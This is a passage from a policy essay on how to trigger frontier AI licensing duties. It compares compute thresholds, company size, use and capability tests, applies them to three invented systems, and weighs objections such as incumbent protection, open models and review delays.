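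*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical check. There is also some doubt about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would leave out fine-tuning, which in 2024 usually added about 1% to the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan report in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that, a year later, industry observers put the figure for all training after the first stage at 10% to 20%. They also ask whether a developer should count the compute that produced its synthetic training data, or count a failed stretch of training twice.

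A bigger problem is that the compute needed for a given capability falls every year. If better methods cut it by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in two years.

Computing at run time weakens the threshold further. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for a model's effective scale, in powers of ten:

effective scale = training compute + 0.7 × extra run-time compute

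A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual compute per task would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations, although it was trained with a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold.

Ord warns that many techniques reach a plateau where more computing doesn't help, and that the gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers. But hacking is that kind of task, and researchers found no plateau when they raised the token limit tenfold in the 2026 tests on simulated networks. Adding run-time computing to the threshold would create a different problem, because a customer could push a model over the threshold by paying for it to think longer.

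It is also unclear where to set a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name a level of training compute to prohibit. The levels range from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference. Compute is fairly easy to measure, but measuring it doesn't show how much is dangerous.

### Company size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on broad AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

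Supporters of a company-based trigger argue that some of the risk comes from the company as a whole. For example, a developer might own a capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's knowledge. A careless company could also let a foreign government steal an important training method, and no test of its models would reveal that risk. Duties that apply to the whole company also cover models it never releases.

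This approach also avoids the need to define a "new model". Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and re-release models, so a law that requires a report on each new one must specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require a covered company to report at regular intervals on any major new capability it had found, and to report major decisions in between.

Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already deal with this in banking and labour law, and that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

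The main weakness of a company-size trigger is that a small firm can do a lot with someone else's model. The California report warns that customary measures such as headcount could miss important developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, while covering huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A spending threshold would mostly avoid covering those huge companies, but it could still miss important developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier.

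The sample law also depends partly on capability. It counts only research aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning comparable to a person's. This is easier to apply than a capability trigger because a company's aims are easier to establish than its models' abilities, but lawyers could still argue about what "comparable" means.

A law can also fail to make clear which companies it covers. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has released a framework that would require every AI company to have a public charter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress itself would approve companies worth $1 billion or more. The framework, which she has not introduced as a bill, does not define "AI company", so the joinery's software supplier can't tell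 whether it would need a charter.

### Use

Regulating use puts duties where the harm happens. A health regulator already knows how a cancelled operation can harm a patient, and it can inspect a hospital without learning how to measure planning in a language model.

From 2018 to 2022, UK governments preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, each in its own field, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). In 2021 the government accepted that this could produce contradictory rules and overlapping duties. The paper proposes an additional regulator for the most advanced AI development, because a sector regulator has little power over how developers train a model.

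Rules triggered by use can also reach much further than their drafters intend. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill on AI in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Under the bill, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the ad.

A general agent also has no fixed use. The joinery's agent keeps the books, but the owner could ask it to screen job applicants tomorrow, and a law on hiring would then apply even though nobody had changed the software. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't serving customers in any industry.

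If use is the trigger, it matters who decides whether a use counts. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software, but largely leaves employers to judge whether their software is covered. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found only 18 published audits. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, but an outsider couldn't tell which. The California report cites this study as a warning against letting companies decide whether a law applies to them.

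### Three systems under four triggers

Lexicon, the first of three invented systems, is a chat model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has no tools or saved memory. Its developer spends $4 billion a year on AI research.

Ferret is a small open model trained with 10^24 operations. A ten-person security firm has downloaded it, added code execution, internet access and shared notes, and pays for 10,000 times the usual computing on hard problems. The resulting system can break into well-defended networks.

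Wardlist schedules operations for one hospital. It runs on a modest model from a small company, can edit the theatre calendar and remembers which equipment each surgeon needs.

Suppose the compute threshold is 10^26 operations and the company-size threshold is $1 billion a year in AI research spending. The use rule covers health care and finance. The capability rule covers any system that can complete eight-hour tasks and act on outside computers.

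| System | Duties that would suit it | Compute | Size | Use | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | Tests for dangerous knowledge | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Ferret | Full duties for a dangerous agent | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught, if someone tests it |
| Wardlist | Patient-safety rules only | Not caught | Not caught | Caught | Not caught |

Compute and company size are good reasons to test Lexicon, which might help someone make a weapon, but not to make its developer limit run lengths or approve payments, since Lexicon can't act on anything. A regulator that tested the model in the best available harness might decide that it met the capability rule. That would be sensible if the developer planned to add tools or publish the weights, but otherwise the duties would apply too early.

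Only the capability trigger covers Ferret. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes such a case, where a model of modest ability becomes a powerful agent once someone adds tools and lasting memory. But the security firm may never run the test, and a regulator may not know that the firm exists. Extending the use rule to cybersecurity would cover Ferret, but also every company that sells ordinary antivirus software.

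The use rule gives the right answer for Wardlist. A looser capability rule that applied to any system with memory or tools would wrongly require a frontier licence for filling in a calendar. But the use rule depends on which uses it lists. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage but not routine scheduling, so a hospital agent might fall outside it until it had to choose between two urgent patients.

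### Compute first, capability second

Heim and Koessler would combine two triggers. Developers who used more than a set amount of compute would have to notify the regulator and test their models, and the test results would determine which safeguards they needed. A developer might have to take some precautions at first, but could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary. Similarly, American environmental regulators check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they carry out a full risk assessment.

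A law could use spending instead of compute as the first stage, or use both. The FRONTIER Act already resembles this design, since size and compute determine who is covered and the developer's own capability thresholds affect what it must do next.

The two-stage design works well for two of the three invented systems. Lexicon's developer would have to test it but wouldn't face duties meant for agents, and Wardlist would never enter the scheme. But the first stage would miss Ferret, however dangerous it was.

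The design also reduces the problem of definition. If a test of planning misclassified one system in ten, it would make about 200 mistakes among 2,000 systems but only two among 20, and a regulator can investigate two disputes properly. But the test would be just as likely to be wrong about any one of those 20 systems, and their developers can afford the best lawyers. Somebody would also still have to decide what "planning" means. With so few firms, the regulator could judge each case individually, so the statute's wording could be less exact, but officials would have more discretion.

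Several additions could help catch Ferret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises the possibility of several thresholds, any one of which would be enough, one for general capability and others for particular dangers. Ord considers a lower compute threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from a lot of computing at run time. He concedes that this would complicate the rule. The lower threshold would also put the duty on whoever published Ferret's model rather than the firm that turned it into a weapon.

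The regulator could look for such firms through cloud providers. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI at run time, and found that the basic technology for 15 was already in commercial use. But Ansari assumed that the company running the model cooperates. Ferret's owner could avoid the cloud by buying its own computers, although the cost of so much run-time computing would limit how many copies it could run.

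Capability tests can improve the first stage too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that evaluations would help regulators adjust the compute threshold, but are not sufficient as the main trigger for a pause. If models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations began to pass tests that had once required 10^26, the regulator could lower the threshold.

### Objections to licensing itself

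#### Protection for established companies

Critics of licensing often argue that it would protect the companies that already have licences. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) predicts an "insurmountable market-entry barrier" for many newcomers. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how approval regulation might work for frontier AI, notes that experienced firms tend to get approval faster and with less evidence, even if nobody has influenced the regulator.

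Regulators may also come to favour the industry they supervise. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball makes this a central objection to a government AI regulator and notes that it can happen without corruption. Anderljung and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to licensing, accept both dangers and want regulators to have the power to stop licensed companies from abusing their market position.

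Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that concentration among companies supplying technology to websites rose by 17% soon after the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018. That law required no licence, but it applied to small companies, which a frontier licence could exempt.

An exemption would remove much of the burden. If a licence cost $20 million a year to maintain, that would be 2% of a $1 billion research budget but 40% of a $50 million one. A high threshold would spare the smaller company this cost until it grew large enough to need a licence. Jayapal would go further and use the licence to reduce concentration, by forbidding a company to own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on.

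President Trump makes almost the opposite objection. In September, after several AI company leaders called for slower development, he wrote that strong regulation would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A rule that bankrupted the leading companies wouldn't protect them from competition, so the two objections can't both be right about the same licence.

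#### Open models

A licence that restricts publishing model weights would affect researchers as well as competitors. The California report says open models benefit science, privacy and competition, and finds that their developers are more transparent on average. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty, and might achieve little without cooperation between countries.

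The usual reply is to exempt open models below a certain level of danger. That requires a definition of "open", and *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) shows how far existing definitions differ. Many companies call any model with downloadable weights open, even if they restrict its commercial use. Under Singapore's framework, developers should publish everything needed to retrain the model, including the data. A licence condition could avoid this disagreement by referring only to downloadable weights, because a model can't be recalled once others have downloaded its weights.

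#### Delay

Sam Altman's fear that prior approval would make the United States lose its lead is an objection to delay. Frontier time horizons are doubling every four months, so they would grow by about 41% during a 60-day review.

Belfield replies that companies already plan frontier training runs carefully, so sharing a risk assessment with the government would add little work. He estimated in 2024 that each leading company could manage only one or two such runs a year. Releases have since become more frequent (Claude Opus 4.6 came about three months after Opus 4.5), but a new release doesn't always need a new large training run. Approving some changes in advance, as the FDA does, would help with routine updates, but not with a new model whose abilities nobody can predict.

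#### Reasons not to look

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the most direct objection to capability conditions. If a dangerous capability brings expensive duties, a developer has a reason not to check whether its model has it. The public would then know less than it does now, because it relies heavily on developers to find and report these capabilities.

The two-stage design answers this objection fairly well, because a developer above the compute or spending threshold would have to run the tests whatever it expected to find. The developer could still run them badly, so the regulator would need to set a minimum effort for each test. If the regulator also presumed that an untested model had the capability, a developer would gain nothing by refusing to test.
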